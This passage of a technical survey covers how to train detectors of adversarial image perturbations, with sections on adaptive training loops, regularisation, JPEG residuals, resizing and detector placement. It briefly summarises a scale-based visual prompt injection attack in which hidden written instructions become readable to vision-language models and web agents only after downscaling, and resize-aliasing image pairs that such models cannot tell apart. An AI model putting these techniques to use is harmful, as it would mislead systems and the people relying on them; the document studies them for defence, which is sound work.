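In all the methods so far, the attacks take no account of the detector. An attacker who knows the detector may look for perturbations that it misses, and no stored training set contains these, because they depend on the detector's current weights. Metzen and colleagues therefore made new examples throughout training, in a loop:

1. Take a batch of clean images and select each one for attack with probability 0.5.
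2. Make new adversarial examples from the selected images, taking into account both the target classifier and the detector as it currently stands. A randomly drawn weight sets the balance between the two.
3. Train the detector on the resulting mixture of clean and attacked images.
4. Repeat with the next batch and the updated detector.

The same photograph gets a different perturbation each time it appears in training, so the detector cannot memorise a single perturbation for it. The random weight adds further variation by making some perturbations target mostly the classifier and others mostly the detector.

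The loop could in principle never settle, with the detector forgetting old perturbations as it learns new ones, but Metzen and colleagues found that training stabilised without careful tuning. They tested the result on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to one grey level, counting only attacks that fooled the classifier. The standard detector's accuracy had fallen close to chance against the attacker's best settings, but the detector trained in the loop stayed above 70% at every setting.

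The loop takes a lot of computation because the engineer cannot prepare the attacks in advance. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 500 epochs and ten-step PGD, attacking half the images in each epoch takes 25 million forward-backward passes through both the classifier and the detector. Generating a stored set of attacks takes only 100,000 passes, through the classifier alone.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, reduced the computation by using the loop only in the second half of training. They trained six pixel-reading detectors on ordinary PGD images for 20 epochs, then for another 20 on attacks made against both the classifier and the current detector. Every batch contained the clean images and their attacked copies. The table gives the six detectors' average AUC, where 1 means that every attacked image scored above every clean one.

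| Test | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | SVHN, before | SVHN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detector-aware attack used in training | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Related detector-aware attack | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

An AUC near 0 means the detector almost always rated attacked images as cleaner than clean ones, which is much worse than guessing. Testing on ordinary PGD had not revealed this, because the scores there were perfect. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the two detector-aware attacks succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on average before the change and at most 2% of the time afterwards. The detectors also kept an AUC of at least 0.94 when the attack targeted a classifier they had not trained with.

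These results are far higher than the 70% from 2017, but Lapid and colleagues tested on stronger perturbations, which are easier to detect. Their budget was 16/255, compared with one grey level in the earlier experiment. They also trained only at that budget, and a detector trained only on strong perturbations may miss weaker ones, just as the face detector trained at 10 grey levels missed almost everything at 3. Drawing a new budget for each image during training would require no extra attack steps.

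The tests also used only the training attack and a close relative of it. After the extra training, these attacks stopped making progress after a few steps, which Lapid and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. It can also be a sign of gradient masking, which the 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues defines as hiding the gradients an attack needs without removing the underlying weakness. According to the review, early adversarial training of classifiers seemed robust for this reason until researchers tried other attacks.

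## Regularising the detector

Weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and early stopping regularise the detector without changing the input image, so they cannot weaken the perturbation as a random resized crop can. They can still make the detector underfit if they are too strong, and the faintest perturbations will probably be the first it misses.

Most of what engineers know about these four methods comes from ordinary classifiers. There seem to be no published experiments from 2025 or 2026 that isolate any of them in a perturbation detector, so the reasons for using them there come from general practice. *Learning to Verify* uses weight decay and label smoothing, but the ablations summarised in its abstract concern other parts of the method. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* uses dropout, but its ablation varies only the input features. *Unleashing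 the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses weight decay and reports no run without it. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) outlines a suitable design for classifiers, which trains a model once with attacks, random cropping and weight decay, then repeats the training with one of them left out each time.

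### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If L is the detector's loss, η the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient, one step of gradient descent becomes

w ← w − η·(∇L + λ·w) = (1 − η·λ)·w − η·∇L

Weight decay is equivalent to adding (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. A pattern shared by thousands of attacked images does this, but a coincidence in a handful of images contributes little to the average gradient. Weight decay therefore limits overfitting to such coincidences.

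Strong weight decay also has a drawback specific to this task, which is that it discourages sensitivity to faint perturbations. A simple linear detector needs weights twice as large to give the same score to a perturbation half as strong, and doubling the weights quadruples the penalty.

The strength of weight decay depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as the coefficient. *Learning to Verify* trains a classifier and then a verifier, a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and checks its predictions. Both use λ = 0.0005, but the classifier trains for 50 epochs from a learning rate of 0.1 and the verifier for 20 epochs from 0.01. Assuming batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, and allowing for momentum, decay alone would shrink a weight to about 3% of its starting value during the classifier's training, but only to about 91% during the verifier's. A coefficient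 copied from a classifier's training settings may therefore have little effect in a short detector run.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which Metzen and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If the decay term is part of the gradient, Adam divides that too, so weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW avoids this by shrinking the weights in a separate step. *Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model* (2025), which is not about detectors, uses true weight decay with AdamW and an L2 penalty with its other optimisers.

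If the detector starts from a pretrained network, weight decay pulls its weights towards zero and away from their pretrained values. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026), which describes a deepfake detector, gives this as a reason for not using weight decay. The method instead froze 54.42% of the image encoder and averaged the weights from different points in training. Without the averaging, the trainable part still overfitted, and the paper concludes that a range of decay values is worth trying. Another option is to penalise the squared distance from the pretrained weights, ‖w − w₀‖², which pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero.

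Weight decay is too strong when the detector can no longer fit its training set. The training loss then levels off at a high value, and the outputs cluster around 0.5. In *TPV* (2025), simple CIFAR-10 classifiers could still fit their training data with coefficients of up to 0.01. As decay increases, a detector may stop fitting faint perturbations before strong ones, so the engineer should check the training detection rate at the smallest perturbation budget separately.

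### Dropout

During training, dropout sets each unit's activation hᵢ to zero with probability p and scales up the rest:

h̃ᵢ = mᵢ·hᵢ / (1 − p), where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

The division keeps the average activation the same. Once training ends, every unit stays on.

Dropout discourages the detector from relying on a few units. If unit i contributes cᵢ to the detector's logit, dropout with probability p adds noise with variance p/(1 − p)·Σcᵢ² to the logit. Suppose p is 0.5 and the contributions add up to 4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 if 64 units contribute equally, but 2 if only 4 units do. More noise raises the training loss, so the detector learns to spread its evidence across units. Dropout does not prevent the detector from relying on a cue that can affect many units at once, such as a difference in file format between clean and attacked images.

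Dropout belongs in the later layers, because dropping input pixels can change the image far more than an adversarial perturbation does. Dropping a pixel value of 120 changes it by 120 grey levels, which is 15 times the largest change allowed by a budget of 8. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* applies dropout after hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Although the network is small, it has about 52,000 parameters for 43 input features, which gives it ample capacity to memorise its training data.

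When dropout is too strong, training and test loss both rise, as *TPV* found with rates of up to 0.7 after every hidden layer. The engineer should measure the training loss again with dropout off, because dropout's noise inflates the loss recorded during training. In preliminary experiments for *Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model*, dropout either made no difference to how reliably the models trained or made the outcome unpredictable. Those experiments were on a different problem, but detectors of faint perturbations already sometimes get stuck at chance, and more noise could make this worse.

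### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less certain targets, such as 0.95 for attacked images and 0.05 for clean ones. Let z be the logit and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the detector's output. The loss for an attacked image is then

ℓ(z) = −0.95·log σ(z) − 0.05·log(1 − σ(z))

Its slope is σ(z) − 0.95, which is zero when the output is exactly 0.95. The ideal logit is therefore

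z = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

and for a clean image it is −2.94. With a label of 1, the slope is σ(z) − 1, which is negative for every z, so training goes on raising the logit without bound. At a logit of 10, an unsmoothed label still pushes it up very slightly, whereas the smoothed target pushes it back down with a slope of 0.05.

Label smoothing limits overconfidence. A detector that has already separated its training images can keep reducing an unsmoothed loss by scaling up its weights, without learning anything new. With smoothed targets, scaling up the weights no longer reduces the loss once the logits reach ±2.94.

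The same label smoothing value produces different targets depending on the number of classes. *Learning to Verify* uses smoothing of 0.05, and its verifier predicts which of ten classes an image belongs to. Under the usual convention, which divides the 0.05 equally among all the classes, the correct class has a target of 0.955. In a two-class detector, the same value gives targets of 0.975 and 0.025, with ideal logits of ±3.66. Targets of 0.95 and 0.05 require smoothing of 0.1.

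Smoothing also changes how to read the results. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the loss cannot fall below 0.199, so comparisons between settings should use the unsmoothed loss, as *TPV* does. A detection threshold of 0.99 may flag almost nothing, because training with these targets discourages scores much above 0.95.

#### Wrong labels and weak perturbations

Label smoothing suits mislabelled examples better than examples of varying strength, though it helps only partly with either. Rounding can erase the perturbation from some attacked images, which then wrongly keep the presence label 1. A detector with enough capacity can memorise these images, and with unsmoothed labels training would keep raising their logits. Smoothing limits the damage by stopping this rise at 2.94. But while the detector still gives such an image an output near 0, smoothing only changes the slope from −1 to −0.95,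 so the wrong label affects training almost as much as it would without smoothing. Removing these images is better when the engineer can find them by comparing the clean and attacked copies after rounding.

These labelling errors also go in only one direction, because rounding can erase a perturbation from an attacked image but cannot add one to a clean image. Targets of 0.95 for attacked images and 0.01 for clean ones would reflect this better than symmetrical smoothing, although this suggestion comes from the arithmetic and has not been tested.

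Label smoothing gives perturbations of every strength the same target. A change of 1 grey level and a change of 16 both get 0.95, so the loss penalises the detector for a logit above 2.94 on the stronger one, even though the evidence for it is stronger. Adversarial vertex mixup includes strength in the label, but it gives real attacks weak labels. When perturbation budgets vary, very light smoothing or none makes more sense.

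Smoothing is too strong when the ideal logits are so close together that ordinary variation between images makes the classes overlap. For example, targets of 0.7 and 0.3 give ideal logits of only ±0.85. *TPV* tried smoothing of up to 0.9 and found that too much smoothing, like too much dropout, raised both training and test loss.

### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out images stops improving. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) set aside 10% of the training examples and used this rule:

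1. Measure accuracy on the held-out examples every 400 steps, where a step is one batch of 128 examples.
2. Record the highest accuracy so far.
3. Stop after four checks without a new highest accuracy, or after 50 epochs.

Training rarely ran for the full 50 epochs. Four checks covered a little under two epochs on the training set of about 124,000 examples, but would cover about ten on the 20,000 clean and attacked images in the ImageNet experiment by Metzen and colleagues. An engineer who copies the stopping rule should therefore first convert the interval between checks from steps to epochs.

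Early stopping limits memorisation because neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual examples, including mislabelled ones. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) tested a stopping rule that uses no held-out images on image classifiers trained with some wrong labels. In one set of tests, the rule picked a stopping point where accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of the best reached at any time in training. Adding dropout raised the accuracy at that point from 81.6% to 83.6%, so the two methods can complement each other.

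Training has stopped too early if the held-out accuracy was still rising, even unevenly. A perturbation detector can also get stuck at chance accuracy for a while, as one did in the ImageNet experiment by Metzen and colleagues, and a rule that allows only four checks without improvement could end the run during such a plateau. It is safer to start counting these checks once the unsmoothed loss has fallen clearly below 0.69, the value for a detector that has learned nothing.

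Early stopping can prevent only the kinds of overfitting that the held-out images reveal. If these images contain the same attack as the training set, the detector's accuracy on them may keep rising while it specialises in that attack. *Learning to Verify* keeps the version of its verifier with the best average of clean accuracy and accuracy under an attack on both networks. It then uses a separate set of images to choose the detection thresholds.

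### Limits on capacity

An engineer can also restrict what the detector is able to learn. The standard procedure is to freeze the target classifier and train a small head on one of its layers, so the head cannot alter the features it receives. Such a head can still have enough weights to overfit. The one that Metzen and colleagues attached to VGG16 had five convolutional layers with 196 feature maps each, or about 2.3 million weights, and was trained on 20,000 images.

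A detector head trained on a frozen network can't recover traces of an attack that the chosen layer has discarded, and Metzen and colleagues found that the best layer depended on the attack. An engineer may also need to train a new head whenever the target classifier changes.

Zhang and colleagues kept the pretrained model CLIP frozen and trained only small added parts to detect attacked faces. On FGSM images, a version with 0.59 million trainable parameters was 99.87% accurate, compared with 97.92% for a ResNet-18 with 11.18 million. This does not show that training fewer parameters caused the improvement, because CLIP had also been pretrained on hundreds of millions of images. Of two other versions with the same pretraining, the one with fewer trainable parameters did slightly worse. Training 12,000 parameters in the text prompts gave 99.49% accuracy, while training 0.59 million in an image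 adapter gave 99.82%.

Zhang and colleagues' detector had few trainable parameters but still specialised in the attack it was trained on. After training on FGSM at 5/255, its accuracy was 99.95% on FGSM but 94.47% on TIPIM, an attack that disguises a face's identity. Its macro-F1 score, which weights the clean and attacked classes equally, fell from 99.81% to 84.39%.

Zhang and colleagues trained their detector with Gaussian blur and random resized crops that kept as little as 8% of the image. Its high accuracy seems to conflict with the warnings about both. One possible explanation is that the encoder was frozen, so training on weakened perturbations could change how the added parts used CLIP's features but could not make the encoder itself ignore fine detail. The crops also came from images 256 pixels wide, so the smallest were about 72 pixels across and had to be enlarged, which loses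 less information than shrinking. Zhang and colleagues report no version trained without cropping or blur, so the detector may have worked well despite these augmentations.

#### Simple classifiers on fixed features

A stricter limit is to compute a fixed list of features and train only a simple classifier on them, as Kumar and Agarwal did for visible patches. In FeatureLens, Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, on the same 51 image statistics. These are averages of their results over four sources of attacked images:

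| Classifier | Accuracy, same attack as in training | Accuracy, other attacks | AUC, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 98.1% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Small neural network | 99.5% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.6% |

The averages for other attacks include a mixed test set that also contains the training attack, so they slightly overstate accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. The support vector machine was the least accurate classifier on familiar attacks and the most accurate on unfamiliar ones, which looks like the usual benefit of a more constrained model. But it also had the lowest AUC, meaning that the other two, more flexible classifiers ranked attacked images above clean ones more reliably. Their thresholds suited new attacks less well, so an engineer who can reset the threshold might prefer one of them.

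A detector built on fixed features cannot use evidence that its designer did not think to measure. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that simple classifiers capture complex relationships between features less well than deep networks. When they kept only the 37 most useful of their 51 statistics, performance fell by about 5%, so even features that look unimportant can matter.

At the extreme, *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* trains no detector. It compares CLIP's representation of an image with a few fixed captions and uses a small validation set. Such a method has no attack examples to overfit, but it also cannot learn to find perturbations that barely shift CLIP's representation. The paper reports that stronger perturbations shift the representation further, so the faintest ones are likely to be the hardest to detect.

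### Removing the picture from the input

A residual restricts the detector by removing most of the photograph before the detector receives it. Let J(x′) be a JPEG-compressed and then decompressed copy of an image x′. The residual is

r = x′ − J(x′)

JPEG preserves broad shapes and gradual shading, so these largely cancel in the subtraction. The difference contains what JPEG discarded, including fine detail from the photograph and, in an attacked image, part of the perturbation.

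Suppose the pixel values of a photograph have a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, and the detail that JPEG discards, called the residual, has a standard deviation of 5. A perturbation of ±4 at every pixel accounts for about 0.4% of the attacked image's variance. If JPEG discards the whole perturbation, the perturbation accounts for about 39% of the residual's variance. A detector trained on the residual therefore has far less opportunity to memorise faces, objects or lighting, and these no longer obscure the signal it needs.

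Nicholson and Emanuele measured how much this helps with a related task, identifying which attack produced an image. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier using photographs from ten ImageNet classes and kept only the successful attacks. FGSM, PGD under the L∞ norm, PGD under the L2 norm and Square, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs, each had four budgets. With a universal adversarial patch, this made 17 classes. They then trained a separate ResNet-50 to name the class from different inputs, repeating each training run four times from new random weights:

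| Input | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 54.84% | 15.62 points |
| Compressed-sensing residual | 55.39% | 1.87 points |
| JPEG residual, quality 25 | 84.49% | 1.46 points |
| JPEG residual, quality 75 | 85.05% | 0.83 points |
| True perturbation | 99.4% | 0.15 points |

The JPEG residual is computed from the attacked image alone, so it contains no information that the image lacks. The gain of 30 points must therefore come from making the signal easier to learn. The large variation between the runs on attacked images also suggests a training problem. The learning rate of 0.01, ten times the usual default for Adam, may cause part of this problem, so better settings might narrow the gap.

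The choice of residual matters. The residual from compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from a random sample of its pixels, worked no better on average than the attacked image. The near-perfect result for the true perturbation suggests that most of the remaining errors with JPEG come from a poor estimate of δ. A defender never has the true perturbation, so that result is an upper limit that can't be reached in practice.

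Nicholson and Emanuele also looked for shortcuts the network could have used to tell attacks apart. They found no obvious grouping of attacks by the amount of damage to the image, and two different attacks tended to turn a given class into similar wrong classes. This makes it less likely that the network was identifying attacks by the damage or the wrong class.

These figures measure attack identification, not detection, because all 17 classes contain attacked images. Nicholson and Emanuele also distinguish identifying an attack from deciding whether an image is clean. Detection is easier in that mistaking a budget of 1/255 for 2/255 would not matter, but harder in that the detector must also recognise that the residual of a clean photograph contains only ordinary detail. Most of the identification mistakes involved small budgets, where attacked images are closest to clean ones.

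A residual also omits any part of the perturbation that JPEG preserves. A coarse pattern that repeats every 32 pixels will mostly survive compression and then cancel in the subtraction, so an attacker who knows that the detector uses the residual could favour such patterns. The engineer could recover this evidence by giving the detector both the image and the residual, but that would also restore the picture content that the detector can memorise.

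## When images are resized or compressed before detection

An engineer can train a detector on images that have not been resized or compressed, but often cannot prevent these changes once the detector is in use. A website may shrink an uploaded photograph, save it again as a JPEG and pass it to a program that shrinks it once more for the classifier. If an attacker altered the photograph before the upload, a detector trained on such unprocessed images may not recognise what remains of the perturbation after these steps.

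This is the best reason to train on resized and compressed images. Whether it outweighs the damage to the signal depends on where the detector runs in the processing chain, and on whether the detector must flag every perturbation or only those that mislead the classifier.

### The case for training on degraded images

The clearest evidence comes from deepfake detectors, which look for signs that software has altered a face. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations*, degraded the training images in four steps, each applied at random and with random strength:

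1. Change the brightness or contrast (50% of images).
2. Blur the image (50%).
3. Add random noise (30%).
4. Compress it as a JPEG at a quality between 10 and 95 (70%).

The table gives the AUC of one of the detectors, a capsule network, after different kinds of training. The resizing test shrank each image by a factor of 4, 8 or 16 and then enlarged it again.

| Training images | Untouched test images | JPEG | Resized |
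|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched only | 99.2% | 78.0% | 57.6% |
| Several levels of video compression | 94.5% | 90.5% | 67.3% |
| AugMix (mostly geometric and colour changes) | 98.7% | 78.7% | 67.2% |
| All four steps on every image | 93.1% | 91.0% | 73.6% |
| The four steps at random | 98.2% | 96.1% | 76.9% |

The detector trained on untouched images was nearly perfect on other untouched images but not much better than guessing on resized ones. Degrading training images at random recovered much of the loss and lowered performance on untouched images by one point, whereas degrading every training image lowered it by six. None of the four degradation steps resizes images, so the gain on resized images probably came from blurring, which removes fine detail as resizing does. At a resizing factor of 4, the AUC rose from 67.5% to 93.5%, but at a factor of 16 it rose only from 53.1% to 58.1%.

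Random degradation hardly helped one of Lu and Ebrahimi's detectors, raising its average AUC on processed videos from 81.25% to 81.39%, while another detector, XceptionNet, went from 61.8% to 87.2%. The first detector was trained to find artificial blending marks added to real faces, and Lu and Ebrahimi suggest that the degradation may have damaged these marks. A perturbation detector is in a similar position, because its positive examples also differ from clean ones only by something faint that the engineer added.

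A deepfake's label stays correct however much the image is shrunk, but shrinking a perturbed image can make its label wrong. An image generator also tends to leave similar traces, some of them coarse, in everything it produces, while an attacker computes a new δ for each photograph and can adapt it to the detector. The deepfake results are therefore good evidence that training only on untouched images is risky, but weak evidence about how much degradation a perturbation detector can tolerate.

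JPEG compression counters some attacks better than others. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reported that it often restored the correct class after a small FGSM perturbation, but failed as the perturbation grew. *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019) found that stronger compression greatly reduced errors on attacked images but slightly increased them on normal ones. Compression was less useful in the more recent *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, where JPEG at quality 90 helped attacked detectors a little, but heavier compression weakened the evidence the detectors rely on more than it weakened the attack.

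If an upload service compresses every image, the attacks that still fool the classifier will tend to be the stronger ones. Engineers who label attacks by whether they succeed should do so after compression, or the training set will include many weak attacks that no longer fool the classifier.

### How much of the perturbation arrives

Suppose an attacker changes every value in a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by +8 or −8 grey levels, with independent signs, and the system then shrinks it to 224 by 224 by area averaging. Each side shrinks by a factor of 1,024/224 ≈ 4.57, so each new pixel is the average of about 4.57² ≈ 20.9 old ones. Averaging n independent values divides their standard deviation by √n, which gives

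8 / √20.9 ≈ 1.75 grey levels

The actual figure is closer to 1.6, because neighbouring blocks share the pixels on their borders. A detector trained only on changes of 8 levels could easily miss a change this small, just as Wang and colleagues' face detector, trained on strong perturbations, missed weak ones.

If the attacker instead works at the classifier's own input size and submits a file of 224 by 224 pixels, the system doesn't need to resize it, and the perturbation keeps all 8 levels. Training a detector for this system on shrunken perturbations doesn't help, and may teach it to ignore the sharp detail that would have revealed the attack.

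The attacker can also compute δ for the large photograph while taking the resize into account. With area averaging, most source pixels affect only one output pixel. FGSM changes all the source pixels that affect only a given output pixel in the same direction, whichever helps the attack there. Averaging hardly cancels the resulting blocky pattern, so most of the 8 levels survive. Even without such blocks, a wave that repeats every 32 pixels in the photograph keeps about 97% of its height along each axis, though it repeats every 7 pixels in the small image. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) mentions coarse perturbations that attackers construct by down- and upsampling so that they survive resizing.

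The figure of 1.75 therefore applies to an attacker who ignores the resize. If the attacker plans for it, a detector placed after the resize may receive a strong signal with an unusually coarse texture. If both kinds of attacker are plausible, the engineer should include perturbations from both in the training set.

### Every perturbation, or only the harmful ones?

Some differences between images vanish completely when software shrinks them. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, start from the fact that common resizing programs store their averaging weights as whole numbers. Before the final rounding, the resize is then an exact linear operation K on whole numbers, and there can be a pattern D, not zero everywhere, for which

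K · D = 0

Resizing can turn two different images, x and x + D, into small images that are identical down to the last bit. Cakiroglu and colleagues used this to make pairs of visibly different pictures that need opposite answers to the same question but that a vision-language model cannot tell apart. Their method could build such pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they checked, and they proved that it could not for the other three.

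If resizing completely removes a perturbation, no detector placed after the resize can tell the perturbed image from the original. But if the classifier also receives only the resized image, that perturbation cannot change its answer. Any perturbation that does change the answer must leave some difference in the classifier's input. A detector that reads the same input has access to that difference, though it may fail to learn it.

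If a team only wants to prevent misclassification, it can place its detector after the resize without missing any attack that could fool the classifier. Finding out whether someone is tampering with the images requires the earliest available copy, because an attack that fails at 224 pixels is still an attempt. A platform that sends uploads to several models with different input sizes also needs the earliest copy, since a perturbation that vanishes for one model may still mislead another.

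### Four ways to place the detector

The table compares four designs for a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and a classifier that takes 224 by 224.

| Design | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detect before the resize | 21 times as many pixels to process | Harmful content that appears only after shrinking |
| Detect on full-resolution tiles | 25 detector runs per photograph | Evidence spread thinly over many tiles, and more chances of a false alarm |
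| Train on the exact deployed processing | New training data whenever the processing changes | Images that arrive by another route, and perturbations that are almost erased |
| Combine full-resolution and resized branches | The computation of both, plus a rule for combining them | Detail that the upload has already removed from both branches |

No published experiments seem to compare all four on perturbation detectors, so the choice has to be based on how each one works.

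#### Before the resize

Running the detector before the resize gives it the attacker's original pixel values, provided nothing else has altered the file. The detector will also flag perturbations that the resize would have made harmless, which is useful if the goal is to spot tampering but otherwise produces unwanted alarms. If a website has already shrunk or compressed the upload, running the detector before the classifier's own resize will not recover the lost detail.

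An attacker can also hide content that takes effect only when an image is shrunk. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made images containing written instructions that models did not pick up at 512 by 512 pixels but could read after the images were shrunk drastically. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average against four closed-source models. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 6.85% at 224 by 224, so the attack mainly threatens systems that work from thumbnails. Zhao and colleagues measured whether models could read the text, but a detector of unusual pixel patterns might still find something odd in the large image.

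#### Full-resolution tiles

Splitting a large photograph into tiles lets a detector with a small input examine it without interpolation. A photograph measuring 1,024 pixels on each side needs five overlapping 224-pixel tiles along each axis, or 25 in all. If the perturbation is spread evenly, each tile has only about 22% of the whole photograph's signal-to-noise ratio. A visible patch is different because one tile may contain all of it.

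The false-positive rate also needs attention. If each tile of a clean photograph has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one among 25 is

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

Keeping the rate for the whole photograph at 1% would require a rate of only 0.04% for each tile. Tiles from the same photograph usually make related errors, so the real figure will be lower than 22%, but the engineer should set the threshold on whole photographs. Averaging the tile scores suits a perturbation that covers the whole photograph, while taking the highest score suits a patch.

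A perturbation detector that uses averaging could miss a small altered region if it counts clean areas as evidence against an attack. Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar weakness. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) tested an existing detector on real photographs in which a generator had repainted about half the pixels. Its average precision was only 6.1%, because it treated the untouched parts of each photograph as evidence that the image was real. Retraining the last layer to ignore such evidence raised average precision to 97.5%.

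#### The exact deployed processing

This design puts training images through the same steps as real ones. The engineer attacks each photograph at the size the attacker would have, puts the clean and attacked copies through the same upload and resizing steps, and trains the detector on the results. The attack has to come before the resize, because transforming the photograph first would give the detector perturbations several times too strong. Transforming first is right for an attacker who works at the classifier's input size.

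Keeping the detector up to date with changes in image processing takes the most effort. A new resizing library or a different JPEG setting can alter the images that reach the detector, and a public website may receive images from many services with different settings. Some defences also process images. *Shield* (2018) compressed each 8-by-8 block of an image at a randomly chosen quality to remove perturbations, and trained the target classifier on compressed images so that it could still classify them. A detector placed after such a defence would need to train on images compressed in the same way.

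Resizing or compression will remove almost all of the perturbation from some attacked images. As with perturbations lost to rounding, the engineer should compare the clean and attacked copies of each image after processing and drop pairs that barely differ.

#### Two branches

A combined detector has one branch that takes full-resolution tiles or crops, where it can detect fine patterns that resizing would weaken. A second branch takes the classifier's resized input and can detect patterns that appear only after resizing. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer holds if a model has a parallel high-resolution branch, unless the two images become identical before the branches split.

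If either branch can flag an image and each has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate can reach 2%. Training the branches jointly allows a more flexible rule, but the detector may then rely almost entirely on whichever branch is easier to learn from. Leaving out one branch at random during training would discourage this. A system with a known input size and a single classifier probably doesn't need two branches. They make more sense for a platform that must record tampering as well as prevent errors.

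### Lessons from detectors of AI-generated images

Two studies from 2025 give some idea of how to train a detector to tolerate resizing, but both concern generated images, so the differences in signal described above apply.

*Composite Data Augmentations for Synthetic Image Detection Against Real-World Perturbations* searched for the best mixture of augmentations for a detector trained on 720,000 images, half real and half made by one generator. The main search was greedy. It trained one model per augmentation, kept the best augmentation, then repeated the process with each of the others added to it. The best mixture was JPEG compression, blur and colour inversion, which raised mean average precision by 22.53% relative to a model trained without them. Colour changes generally made little difference, so JPEG compression and blur probably account for most of the gain.

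Using more than three augmentations did not improve results and sometimes seemed to worsen them, perhaps because the extra augmentations altered too much of the original image. A greedy search tries only a few of the possible combinations, so a better mixture of four may exist. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best mixtures over several generations. It reached 71.53%, against 78.31% for the greedy search, but it ran for only eight generations of five candidates and trained on four of the 20 image categories.

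Resizing the test images to 224 by 224 cut the models' mean average precision by a relative 28% to 42%. The study attributes the loss mainly to the test sets with higher-resolution images. This fits the worked example, since a larger image loses more detail when shrunk to the same size. One of the affected sets consists of faces that Rajan and Lee describe as 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so resizing shrank them by the same factor of 4.57.

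Rajan and Lee's recipe avoids that loss of detail at test time by neither cropping nor resizing the image. Their network accepts images of any size because it averages its features over all positions. They trained it on crops of 96 by 96 pixels with JPEG, blur, noise and cutout, and added random resized crops to make it tolerate resizing. They report no version of this detector without the random resized crops, so how much those crops contributed is unknown.

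The augmentation also had a side effect. The real training images were usually larger than the generated ones, so cropping and shrinking to a common size affected them more. The detector that Rajan and Lee started from had learned to treat shrinking as a sign of a real image. Their remedy uses the form of the final layer, which computes

score = Σᵢ wᵢ·hᵢ + b

Each feature hᵢ is zero or positive, so a feature with a negative weight wᵢ can only make the detector more likely to call an image real. The layer containing these weights was retrained with the rest of the network frozen, and any negative weight was reset to zero after each step. The new detector coped much better with shrunken generated images, but it still tended to mistake enlarged real photographs for generated ones, because the cue from enlargement had a positive weight.

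A perturbation detector could develop the same faults if its clean photographs come from larger files than its attacked ones, so both classes need the same history of resizing and compression as well as the same final size. Retraining the last layer takes little compute and guards against reliance on cues that suggest an image is clean, though nobody seems to have tried it on perturbation detectors.

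The study of composite augmentations also tried a second loss term, which penalises the detector when its features differ between an untouched image and a degraded copy. Mean average precision did not improve, but accuracy rose by 1.4 to 4.1 points. The term is riskier for a perturbation detector because, if degradation has erased the perturbation from the copy, the easiest way to make the features match is to ignore the perturbation in the original too. It makes sense only for pairs in which a measurable part of δ survives.

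### Images sent to vision-language models

Vision-language models, which match images with text or answer questions about them, routinely resize large images, cut them into tiles, or both. Most recent detectors for these models take the model's internal representations as input, so they don't have to choose between full-size and resized pixels. These representations are computed after preprocessing, so they reflect the perturbation in the form that affects the model.

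Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, use the position of an image's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents it. Attacked images tend to lie farther from clean ones than ordinary images do. One version of the detector takes the embedding z, finds the k nearest embeddings z₁ to z_k in a random batch of clean images, and computes

s = (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖

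The detector flags an image if its score s exceeds a threshold. The clean reference batch should have gone through the same upload processing as the images under test. If the reference photographs are pristine and the uploads are heavily compressed, compression alone could increase the distances and cause false alarms.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* measures how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts. It also compares these responses with those for three slightly shifted, blurred or otherwise altered copies. In one test at a 5% false-positive rate, adding this comparison to the prompt features raised the share of PGD attacks caught from 84.0% to 92.2%. The extra copies increased the time per image from about 13 to 29 milliseconds.

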